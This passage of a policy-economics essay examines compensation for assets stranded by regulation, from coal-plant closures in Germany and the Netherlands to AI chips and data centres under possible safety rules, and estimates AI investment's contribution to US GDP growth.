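FERC's charge applied only to contracts signed by July 11, 1994, by which time it had already proposed the policy. Utilities that signed later contracts had to negotiate their own protection. The cut-off gave utilities little opportunity to rush into contracts in the hope of compensation.

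States dealt with the much larger retail market. California's 1996 law froze electricity rates and let utilities use the difference between the frozen rate and their other costs to pay off about $28bn of stranded costs. Customers who switched supplier had to keep paying toward these costs. Pennsylvania let PECO, the Philadelphia utility, collect $5.26bn over 12 years.

These charges depended on forecasts of power prices, and the forecasts were often poor. Natural gas became much more expensive in the 2000s, which raised the price of electricity and made old nuclear plants valuable again. In states that had not arranged to correct the figures later, customers had paid for some losses that never happened. In California, the utilities lost money instead, because wholesale prices rose above the frozen retail rates in 2000. Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest utility, went bankrupt in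 2001.

Order 888 is close to what Sidak and Spulber wanted, and the utilities, unlike AI developers, met their test for a regulatory contract. The change was also meant to give customers cheaper power, so it could not be justified as making the utilities pay for harm they had caused.

### Germany pays RWE and LEAG

Germany paid owners to close their coal plants even though the plants cause harm. A law of August 2020 requires the country to stop generating electricity from coal by 2038. For plants that burn hard coal, which can be imported, the government planned annual auctions until 2026 in which owners bid for money to close. From 2027 it can close the remaining hard coal plants without paying, so an owner who held out for a better price risked getting nothing.

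The government thought auctions would not work for lignite, a low-grade coal that is not worth transporting far. Each lignite plant depends on a nearby mine, and two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned 90% of the capacity. The government instead negotiated with them and agreed in 2021 to pay RWE €2.6bn and LEAG €1.75bn.

EU law generally forbids governments to favour particular companies with public money unless the European Commission approves. RWE argued that the payment did not favour it. It put its loss at €8.7bn (€5.5bn in lost profits and €3.2bn in extra costs) and said that closing its plants without payment would have violated its property rights. To test this argument, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) examined how much German law would have obliged the government to pay if it had simply ordered the closures.

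The Commission thought RWE was probably not legally entitled to compensation. RWE would still own its land and buildings and could use them for something else, so the closures would restrict its property without expropriating it. German law requires payment for a restriction only when the burden on the owner is exceptional and other measures, such as a transition period, cannot relieve it.

RWE had also invested before the law existed. The Commission answered this by citing a 2009 German judgment about an egg farm. The owner had a permit and expected its investment to pay off over 15 to 20 years, but the government introduced stricter welfare standards for hens. The court held that nobody has a right to be shielded from legal change for as long as it takes to write off their investment. The Commission added that Germany had adopted its first climate target in 1995 and a 2020 target in 2007,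 so lignite companies should have seen the change coming. RWE opened its two newest units in 2012, but it had started building them in 2006, before the government set the 2020 target.

Very little of the investment was still unrecovered. According to Germany, 14 of RWE's 16 units would have been fully written off in the company's accounts by the time they closed. The other two would have had about €570m left on the books in 2030. RWE's €2.6bn compensation is more than four times that because Germany was paying for lost future profits and extra costs, not past spending.

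Whether €2.6bn was a fair price for those profits depended on when it was assessed. In 2021 the Commission doubted Germany's estimate, which assumed that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and the average German wholesale price of electricity rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. Germany submitted a new calculation that covered only the units closing by March 2025 and mostly counted profits from 2022 to 2025. The present value of those profits alone was about €2.03bn, more than the €1.72bn present value of the payments. The Commission approved the aid in December 2023 (EU Reporter, *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure*, 2023).

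The price rise also helped the government renegotiate. In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 without extra compensation. In return it could run two older units for another 15 months, while electricity was expensive.

LEAG's agreement avoids some of this guesswork. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that the company first receives money for fixed costs, such as support for workers who lose their jobs. The government will calculate the lost profits by formula when each plant closes, and the total cannot exceed €1.75bn. The Commission approved this in November 2025, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants* (2025). Paying later means taxpayers cover a loss closer to the real one, but it leaves LEAG unsure how much it will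 get.

Germany had practical reasons to pay money it might not have owed. The companies agreed not to sue, so the closures would happen on schedule. RWE shut six units by the end of 2022, before it had received any of the money. But Kaplow's objection to compensation applies here, because a company that sees the government pay polluters to close has less reason to take the next climate target seriously.

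### The Netherlands refuses

In 2019 the Dutch parliament passed a law that required power stations to stop burning coal by 2030 at the latest, and some of them sooner, and offered their owners no money. Two German-based companies, RWE and Uniper, had opened large coal plants in Eemshaven and Rotterdam in 2015 and 2016. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that RWE claimed €1.4bn and Uniper €1bn, and that both had expected to burn coal for around 40 years.

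The companies said that the Dutch government had invited them to build the plants (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted payment for bad investments. Its lawyers had told the court that the only question was whether society must buy off polluters when the state finally has to force them to cut emissions (*Plea of the Dutch state about the coal-fired power stations*, Transnational Dispute Management, 2022).

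On November 30, 2022, the District Court of The Hague ruled for the state. Climate Litigation Database's *RWE and Uniper v. the Netherlands (Ministry of Climate and Energy)* summarises the judgment. The court found that the ban interfered with the companies' property but was lawful. It did not amount to expropriation, because the companies could convert the plants to other fuels such as biomass (mostly wood). They also had years to keep earning money from coal. The judges thought nobody who planned a coal plant from 2009 onwards could have expected to run it without restrictions until 2040, given the public debate about climate change. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022) points out that these were commercial judges, not environmental specialists.

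Both companies appealed, and the appeal court in The Hague ruled against them on June 24, 2025. One of the judgments, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), concerns RWE's older Amer plant, which opened in 1993 and was bought by RWE in 2009. By the time the ban applied to it in 2025, the plant ran entirely on biomass, with €2.3bn of state support for the conversion. RWE had asked for €62m, arguing that the plant would be worthless when the biomass subsidy ended in 2027 because it could no longer switch back to coal. The court answered that the end of the subsidy would then be the main cause of the loss, and the coal ban at most a minor one.

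They still considered the worst case for RWE, in which the plant closed in 2027. The plant had already operated for more than 30 years and its technical life ran to 2033, so they rated the interference as moderate at most. The owner of a nearly new plant would have a stronger claim on that factor. However, on the same day, the Hague Court of Appeal refused Uniper compensation for its Rotterdam plant, which was only nine years old.

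RWE and Uniper had also brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets energy investors take governments to arbitration. Together they asked for €2.4bn, according to SOMO, a Dutch research and campaign group. No tribunal ever decided whether the ban required compensation. EU judges had ruled that investment treaties cannot send disputes between EU companies and EU states to arbitration, and Germany's highest civil court applied this to both claims in July 2023. In October, RWE asked to withdraw its claim, according to a minister's letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023). Uniper had already withdrawn, which GAVC Law says was a condition of its government bailout.

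The Dutch state did compensate coal plants for a different restriction. From January 2022 it limited them to 35% of their capacity, and it lifted the limit that June because of the gas shortage. According to a later ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the compensation for three plants is €497.1m, subject to the Commission's approval.

| Measure | Warning before it applied | Condition of the plants | Payment |
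| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German lignite exit (RWE) | From a few months to ten years | Nearly all written off by closure | €2.6bn |
| Dutch coal ban (RWE and Uniper) | Five to ten years | Two of them almost new | None |
| Dutch 35% limit | Months | Two of them almost new | €497.1m |

The length of notice fits the Dutch decisions better than the amount of unrecovered investment does. The government paid for the limit, which came quickly, but paid nothing for the coal ban, which came slowly. If payments had depended on unrecovered investment, the ban would have produced the largest payment for its size. In Germany, the payment secured the companies' cooperation.

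### What owners of fossil fuels could lose

Coal plants are a small part of what climate policy could strand. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden, Mercure and colleagues, 2022) estimates that oil and gas producers would lose future profits with a present value of more than $1tn if investors came to expect stricter climate policy. The central estimate is about $1.4tn. Like the $4bn in the data-centre example, this is a loss of future earnings. It includes profits from oil that nobody has yet paid to extract, so it does not measure sunk cost.

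They then traced who would bear the loss by following 43,439 oil and gas assets through the shareholdings of 1.8 million companies. Most of it would fall on private investors in rich countries, including some pension savers. Many of the fields are in other countries, but ownership shifts more than 15% of the worldwide risk to investors in rich countries. Governments that own their oil companies would also lose a great deal.

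In a 2023 follow-up study, Semieniuk, the inequality economist Lucas Chancel and others examined which households own the shares. In the United States, the richest tenth would bear about two-thirds of the loss. The poorest half own so little that the government could make up their losses for about $12bn. It could therefore protect small savers for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to compensate the companies.

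### American coal policy since 2025

The Trump administration has gone back to exempting old coal plants and has prevented some from closing. In April 2025 the president gave nearly 70 plants two extra years to meet the EPA's tighter 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions. In February 2026 the agency repealed the tighter limits. The Energy Department also offered $625m to the coal industry, partly for refitting old plants.

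The orders to stay open are harder to explain as protection for investors. Consumers Energy had planned to close its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan on May 31, 2025. Eight days earlier, the Energy Department used a law meant for electricity emergencies to order the company to keep the plant available for 90 days, then renewed the order repeatedly. Later orders covered plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. By the end of September 2025, Campbell had cost $80m more to run than it earned, and FERC let the company spread the cost over electricity customers across much of the Midwest.

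Consumers Energy had compared an old plant's future earnings with the cost of running it and decided to close it, as an economist would advise. The government overruled the company, citing a risk of power shortages. The president's April 2025 order on coal also mentioned the electricity that AI data centres will need. Customers are now paying to keep plants running that their owners wanted to retire. The usual argument about stranded assets leaves out this cost of past investment.

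### Wind farms that won their case

The same administration tried to stop offshore wind farms that were already under construction. On August 22, 2025, the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete and had all its federal permits. The developers, the Danish company Ørsted and its partner Skyborn Renewables, sued. On September 22, Judge Royce Lamberth let them resume work.

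To win such a court order before trial, a company must show that it will probably win the case, that the balance of interests favours it, and that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. Lost money does not usually count as irreparable, because a court can award it later. But companies generally cannot recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful government order of this kind, and judges also treat a loss as irreparable if it threatens to destroy the whole business.

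The developers said they had spent or committed about $5bn. That money was gone whether or not the judge ruled in their favour, so it could not be the irreparable harm by itself. The delay would add about $2.3m a day and might lose them a specialised installation ship booked only until December. If the project collapsed, they expected to pay more than $1bn to get out of contracts, and they would lose the income from a nearly finished wind farm.

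Past spending counted in that last step. As with the half-built data centre, there was little left to pay, so a delay could destroy more. The $5bn also made it believable that the developers would lose a working wind farm and not just a plan for one. But the spending did not help prove that the government had broken the law. For that, the developers relied on the weakness of its reasons for stopping a project it had already approved.

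In December 2025 the department suspended work on five wind farms, this time citing classified information about national security. By early February 2026 judges had let all five resume. Equinor, the Norwegian developer of Empire Wind off New York, told the court that the project would probably have to end if work did not restart by January 16, because it would miss its turn with a construction ship. The judge let work resume on January 15. The five projects were between about 45% and 95% complete, so a developer did not have to be nearly finished to win.

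Having started construction did help developers. In November 2025 Judge Tanya Chutkan let the government reconsider its approval of SouthCoast Wind, off Massachusetts, where construction at sea had not begun. She found that the developer would not suffer immediate and significant hardship while it waited. If a government halted a half-built AI data centre without explaining why, the owner could expect better treatment in court than a company that had only bought the land. But an owner facing a well-reasoned safety rule would still have to show that the rule was probably unlawful, and the amount it had spent would not help it do so.

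## Would safety rules strand AI chips and data centres?

A half-built wind farm can only become a wind farm, but the owner of an AI chip can switch it from training a model to answering customers' questions. A rule that stops one kind of work therefore doesn't have to destroy the chip's value. The loss depends on what else the owner can do:

stranded value = *V* − max(*U*, *A*)

*V* is what the asset would earn without the rule, and *U* is what it would earn in its present use under the rule. *A* is the most it would earn from any other use, including a sale. For the $10bn data centre under the mild safety rule, *V* is $12bn, *U* is $8bn and *A* is $3bn, so the rule strands $4bn.

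The size of *A* depends partly on how many owners the rule affects. If one lab has to stop training, its rivals will readily rent its chips, but if every lab has to stop, all their chips will reach the rental market at once.

### What the chips do now

AI labs use their chips to develop new models, make models safer and serve customers. OpenAI spent $3bn on training compute in 2024 and $1.8bn on serving customers, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025.

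Anthropic seems to use a smaller share of its compute for paying customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated from the company's filing to go public that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users and internal use, so research may take much less than 73%.

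A ban on large training runs would free only some of the chips used for research. Epoch AI found that the final run, which produces the released model, uses a small fraction of research compute. The share was about 12% at the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models, and similar at OpenAI. Most other research work could continue unless the rule also covered experiments.

It is less clear how easily a lab can move chips between uses. In the filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure that suits them poorly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may also have no control over the chips on which cloud companies run their models.

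Research chips bring in no direct revenue, so it is harder to estimate what they would earn without the rule. Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic could sell more compute to customers, and that it keeps chips on research because it values the research more than those sales. But part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. If a halt covers every lab, none falls behind, so each loses less than it would by stopping alone.

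### What outlasts the chips

Switching off AI chips saves their owner little money. Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, modelled a small data centre that serves customers. The equipment and building made up 87.3% of its total cost, and electricity 3.7%. All running costs together came to about an eighth of the total, so the owner would lose less by renting the chips out at a quarter of their full cost than by switching them off.

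Kingsley assumes that the equipment lasts four years and is then worth 15% of its price, so it loses about 21% of its price each year. Google's six-year accounting life implies about 17%. Both figures rest on assumed useful lives rather than observed resale prices, and a chip could lose value faster when a better one comes out. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says in its annual report (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*) that it brings out a new data-centre design every year.

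About three-quarters of the $51.8m cost of Kingsley's data centre goes on racks of chips, and a fifth goes on the building and its power and cooling systems. Google spends about 35% of its investment on data centres. Between a fifth and a third of the investment could therefore outlast several generations of chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes that solar panels supplying a data centre last 25 years, with one change of batteries after year 13.

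The power connection may be the part of a data centre that other companies want most. Newkirk and colleagues report that the wait for a grid connection exceeds five years in some regions, and the wait for a new gas turbine is four to seven years. A site that already has power would attract other builders even if its chips were worthless, provided the rule still let them build.

The example's $3bn resale value is therefore low for a new centre that other companies can still use. If the centre's costs are split as Google's are, its servers and networking cost $6.5bn and its building and power $3.5bn. Under Kingsley's assumptions, the equipment would be worth about $5.1bn after a year, and the building would have lost little value. The $3bn figure is more realistic if many owners have to sell at once or the chips are near the end of their lives.

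### A six-month halt to training

Suppose the centre earns its $12bn evenly over six years, or $1bn every six months. Half its chips do research and half serve customers. The government then halts all training and research on new models for six months. Without the halt, the research half would have earned $6bn over its life. The owner has these options:

| Research half of the centre | Lifetime earnings ($bn) | Loss ($bn) |
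| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it idle, then resume research | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Rent it out at a 40% discount, then resume research | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Sell it | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The owner rents out the research chips at a discount, so the halt costs the owner $0.2bn, less than 2% of what the whole centre would have earned. If finding tenants took two months, the loss would be $0.3bn. If the rule stopped only final training runs and these used 12% of the research chips, the loss at the same discount would be about $0.02bn.

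The 40% discount is a guess, and it would depend on how many chips came onto the market. Epoch AI found that the top labs did not use most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry. If the labs use half of it and spend half of their share on research, a halt would free a quarter of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and at that rate it grows by a quarter in about three months. The glut would be large, but the market already absorbs that much new capacity several times a year.

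A hospital that rents the chips at a discount gains part of what the owner loses, so society's loss is smaller than $0.2bn. Falling prices might also reduce the owner's earnings on the half that serves customers, but those customers would gain the same amount.

At least one AI company has already rented chips to a competitor. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents Anthropic capacity at its Colossus data centres, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). They agreed the price when labs wanted more compute than they could get, so it is a poor guide to rents during a halt that covered every lab.

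### Compute that keeps growing during a pause

A longer pause also changes how much compute there is when research resumes. Gan published several related papers on this in November 2026, modelling the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed.

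At full speed, Gan's lab puts 50% of its compute into research on more capable models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The speed of progress is

*φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *F* is the capability of the lab's best model, *K* is its total compute and *x* is the share it uses for capability research. The function *φ* captures how much better models speed up the research itself. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by 29% rather than by half. A lab that halved its share throughout would finish about four months late, because its compute would keep growing in the meantime.

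The government could also require more safety research without slowing progress. In Gan's main example, the lab raises its safety share from 5% to 14.8% by moving chips from serving customers to safety research. No chips sit idle and every more capable model still arrives on its original date, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the period. The chance that humans lose control of AI falls from 75% to about 58%, or to 51% if the lab does more of the extra safety work early.

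Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what happens when a lab starts a year late because of a pause. The lab then has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path, a year behind, using one-eighth of its compute for research instead of one-half. It can use the difference for safety work or customers. The chips it bought during the pause are useful, and so is any safety research it did while waiting.

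Opponents of a pause see a danger in the same growth. They object that it would create a compute overhang, in which chips pile up while labs cannot train and progress after the pause is much faster than it would have been without one. On a rough estimate from Gan's equations, a lab that returned to its usual 50% share after a one-year pause would do research twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause, and would finish in about 11 months instead of 18. The pause would therefore delay the most capable model by only about five months.

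Gan's assumption that compute quadruples in a year is on the fast side. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI puts growth in total capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the lab would finish about 12½ months after the pause.

Whether a faster finish is more dangerous depends on how one measures risk. Gan assumes that some danger builds up each month a capable model is in use, and some comes from each step to a more capable model, depending on the step's size but not its speed. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of ordinary safety research cuts later danger by almost two-thirds. In this model, development after a pause is faster but less dangerous, because the lab knows more about safety and spends less time at each level of capability.

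The overhang objection therefore depends on something that Gan's model leaves out, perhaps that people need time between models to test them and adapt the rules. Someone who worries about this could still support a pause if the government also limited research compute afterwards. In Gan's replay, the lab returns to research with an eighth of its compute, so there is no burst of progress.

Compute growth is a more serious problem for agreements between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the leader stops, the rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, because it would have more compute by then. Countries that agreed to a pause would have less and less time to respond if one of them cheated. In this example, both countries can be expected to keep the agreement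 for only about 19 months unless monitoring becomes cheaper or they also commit to matching safety research.

These results depend on invented numbers. Gan takes the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's example. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan fits it to the project's other judgments. The stranding result depends most on the assumption that a lab's compute keeps growing whatever the rule. Gan acknowledges that a lab unable to use its freed chips would eventually build less.

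The overhang and stranding objections are hard to make together. Companies will keep buying chips during a pause only if they expect to use them profitably, in which case the pause hasn't stranded much. If the pause makes chips unprofitable, companies will order fewer and the overhang will be smaller. Existing chips that nobody may use during the pause could be both stranded and part of an overhang, which is a reason to let labs rent them out or use them to serve customers.

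### Nvidia's H20 chips

The clearest measured loss from a rule on AI hardware involved chips that Nvidia had not yet sold. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it less powerful than its best chips to comply with American export controls. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5bn charge that quarter for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy. It had sold $4.6bn of the chips earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5bn.

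The $4.5bn charge covers what Nvidia had spent, or had to spend, and did not expect to recover. The formula would instead start with what the chips would have sold for in China, which would have included Nvidia's profit. The charge is therefore a good measure of the sunk cost, but it understates what the rule cost Nvidia.

Nvidia first expected to write off $5.5bn, according to Fortune (2025), but cut that by about $1bn by reusing materials. On its May 2025 results call, the company said the H20 had no market outside China (transcript on VectorShift). By the end of July it had sold about $650m of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180m of the charge as a result (Nvidia, 2025). By Nvidia's own accounts, reuse and resale together reduced the expected write-off by a little over a fifth.

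Most of the loss remained because Nvidia had tailored the H20 to one market, and customers elsewhere could buy something better. An analyst also told Fortune that selling H20s cheaply could take sales from Nvidia's better products, so the company had a reason to accept the loss instead of cutting the price. Nvidia could afford the loss because its revenue that year was $215.9bn.

Nvidia complained that the rule gave it no grace period to sell its inventory, but a grace period would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the chips the government wanted to control.

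The government relaxed the rule within months and granted licences for the H20 in August 2025, but Nvidia earned only about $60m from them. In January 2026 the government eased its policy on a more powerful chip, the H200, and put a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4bn of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

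Kress did not explain the decision, but the Chinese government had been restricting H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Early in November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, without which they could not enter mainland China even with an American licence.

### Rule by rule

The H20's owner could not use the chips in the market it had made them for. Most safety rules would leave a data centre's owner with more options. The table applies the formula to the $10bn centre, assuming again that half its chips do research and that switching them to other work reduces their earnings by 40%:

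| Rule | What the owner does | Stranded value ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and reporting above a compute threshold | Carries on | 0, apart from the cost of complying |
| Moratorium on new construction | Carries on | 0 |
| Six-month halt to training | Rents out the research half | 0.2 |
| Six-month halt to all use | Waits | 1 |
| Limit on total compute that idles a fifth of the chips | Sells that fifth | 1.8 |
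| Permanent capability ceiling | Moves the research half to other work | 2.4 |

**Approval before release** is missing because it affects the model more than the chips, which can do other work while the regulator decides. Suppose a model would earn $2bn from customers, and its developer could get $0.5bn of value by using it internally. Refusing its release strands $1.5bn, whatever the training run cost. A delay also reduces the model's value, because models go out of date quickly. If the developer would replace the model after a year, a three-month review removes a quarter of the time it has to sell it.

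The figure for the capability ceiling depends on whether customers want more of the models that already exist. Gan's model has the same uncertainty, so he compares two extremes, one in which all the chips that research no longer needs can serve customers and one in which none can. In the second case, the owner of the example centre would sell the research half for $1.5bn, and the ceiling would strand $4.5bn. A ceiling only on dangerous skills, such as designing pathogens, would leave most research untouched and strand far less.

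The compute limit looks expensive because the owner cannot avoid the loss by renting out the chips if their use still counts towards the cap. The loss would be well below $1.8bn if the centre had equipment of different ages, because the owner would switch off its oldest chips first and, on Kingsley's assumptions, a three-year-old chip is worth about 36% of its original price. The loss would be higher if every owner had to sell at once and the government did not allow exports.

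A moratorium would mostly hurt companies partway through a project, like the one that lost $7bn on its half-built data centre. Any chips such a company had ordered could go to another data centre, and a buyer might pay well for its place in the queue for turbines. A national ban that also stopped upgrades, like the one in the Sanders bill, would rule out most of these uses inside the country.

### Commitments and debt

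These figures assume that an owner can wait out a halt or find another use for its chips. A company that has promised fixed payments may not be able to do either.

Many labs rent their compute. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If half of that was for research that a six-month halt would stop, then at that rate Anthropic would owe about $10bn for compute it couldn't use as planned. If its contracts let it sublet the chips at a 40% discount, it would lose $4bn, close to Nvidia's H20 charge. If they didn't, it could lose the whole $10bn unless it could use the chips to serve more customers or cancel the contracts. The 90-day exit in its SpaceX contract would limit its loss and pass the rest to SpaceX.

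Long leases are harder to escape. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. The lease spans three to five generations of chips. If a permanent ceiling reduced a lab's need for compute in the third year of such a lease, the lab would still owe 17 years of rent, minus whatever a subtenant paid. A six-month halt would matter much less, because the lab would need the space afterwards.

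Chipmakers also have commitments to suppliers. Nvidia's orders with its suppliers rose from $50.3bn to $95.2bn in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2026). The company says in its annual report that making its products can take more than a year and that it may place orders it cannot cancel. A rule that reduced demand for chips could strand components before they were assembled, and part of the H20 charge was for such components. General-purpose components would be easier to reuse than chips tailored to China.

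Debt can also turn a temporary fall in earnings into a default. Suppose the owner of the example centre must pay its lender $0.9bn every six months. The centre normally earns $1bn in that time, but during a halt, with the research half rented out, it earns $0.8bn. The owner is then $0.1bn short, even though the halt has barely reduced the centre's value. If the lender forced a sale for $3bn, the loss would grow from $0.2bn to nearly $9bn. A single lender would have good reason to wait for its money. A large group of bondholders may find it harder to agree to wait, especially if many data centres are in trouble at once.

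Guarantees also shift some of the loss to chipmakers. According to capefearadvisors, a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic carries about $35bn of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29bn. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe the lenders up to that amount and might have to recover it by leasing out the chips while other owners were doing the same. Nvidia has guaranteed $3.5bn of land, power and building costs for young companies. If one of them fails, Nvidia says it may take over the lease and use the site itself or sublet it.

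## How much would slower AI investment hurt the wider economy?

Under most safety rules, the owner of the $10bn data centre would lose only a small part of its value, but David Sacks warned of harm to the wider economy. He based his warning on the claim that AI accounted for three-quarters of American growth in early 2026, or 1.52 of 2.0 percentage points. That share does not show how much the economy would have grown without AI spending.

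### What 1.52 out of 2.0 measures

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its growth rate. If computers make up 4% of GDP and spending on them rises by 25%, they contribute one percentage point. The contributions of all categories, some of them negative, add up to total growth.

The economics blog MishTalk breaks the 1.52 points into 0.83 for information-processing equipment, 0.51 for software and 0.18 for research and development. These categories include a bank's new payroll system and a drug company's laboratory work, so not all of the 1.52 points come from AI. They also leave out data-centre buildings, which are part of AI investment.

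Shares of growth can mislead when growth is weak. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.5% in the last quarter of 2025, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). A contribution of 1.52 points would have been three times that quarter's growth, so a share of growth can't be read as the share of the economy that depends on AI. BEA also revised its estimate of growth in early 2026, cutting it from 2.0% to 1.6% in May and then raising it to 2.1%, as Fox Business' *US economy grew at 2.1% in first quarter* reports.

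Imports are a bigger problem. GDP measures what a country produces, but the investment figures include equipment from abroad, so statisticians subtract imports in a separate line. If a company spends $100m on servers and $80m of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100m, imports rise by $80m and GDP rises by $20m. Looking only at the investment line therefore counts chips made in Taiwan as American output. Trade subtracted 1.3 percentage points from growth in the first quarter of 2026, and Treasury & Risk (2026) attributes this to a surge in imports that probably reflected demand for computer equipment.

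In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) subtracted net computer imports from AI spending's contribution to growth. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), this lowered the contribution by 0.45 percentage points, to about 0.73. That is about a third of the quarter's growth instead of three-quarters.

Estimates for later quarters vary. The Dutch bank ING calculated that computers and software accounted for 44% of growth in the year to the second quarter, and 36% after subtracting net imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter.

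| Estimate | Period | Share of growth before subtracting imports | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacks's 75%, from official figures | First quarter of 2026 | 76% | Not calculated |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| ING | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% | 36% |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | About zero |

Chinn's measure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs mostly American labour, so the true figure for the third quarter was probably above zero. Some economists still give much larger figures. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo put the recent contribution at about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The Federal Reserve economists' figure would be close to that if they had not subtracted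 imports.

### Where the workers and money would go

Even after subtracting imports, AI investment's contribution to growth overstates what the economy would lose if that investment slowed, because electricians who would have wired data centres may wire hospitals instead. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, complains that people subtract data-centre construction from growth while assuming that nothing else would change.

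In the best-known estimate, the economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of GDP growth. He added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other spending, which might have replaced about half of what AI contributed. He called this second estimate "very rough" (Fortune, 2025).

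*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) gives a more careful estimate. It uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its earlier trend. Spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, with import shares of about 90% for computers and 10% for construction. The remaining quarter comes to about 0.3% of GDP, and the model's final estimate of the effect on GDP is also about 0.3%. Extra spending by people who earn money from the build-out seems roughly to offset the other activity that higher interest rates discourage.

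Adding the consumer spending that comes from the boom in AI shares doubles the effect:

| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre investment alone | About 0.3% higher | About 0.1 points lower |
| Investment and AI share gains | About 0.6% higher | About 0.3 points lower |

If both reversed, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. An economy growing at 2.1% would slow to about 1.6%, which is well short of a recession.

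AI does seem to have displaced other investment. Private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Over the past year, construction spending fell by 22% after inflation on factories, and by 13% each on offices and warehouses. But companies are building fewer offices for reasons besides high interest rates, so a fall in AI spending would not revive all of these projects.

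Interest rates take months to affect construction, so a sudden stop in AI investment would put electricians out of work before other projects, such as a hospital, had been planned. The model also assumes that a bust has the opposite effects of a boom, which Furman himself questions. It still improves on the 75% figure because it allows for a response from the rest of the economy.

None of these estimates includes what AI might do for productivity. A rule that delayed a large productivity gain could cost far more than the lost construction work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far, so a delay would hold back future gains rather than take away ones the economy already depends on.

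### Forecasts of a downturn

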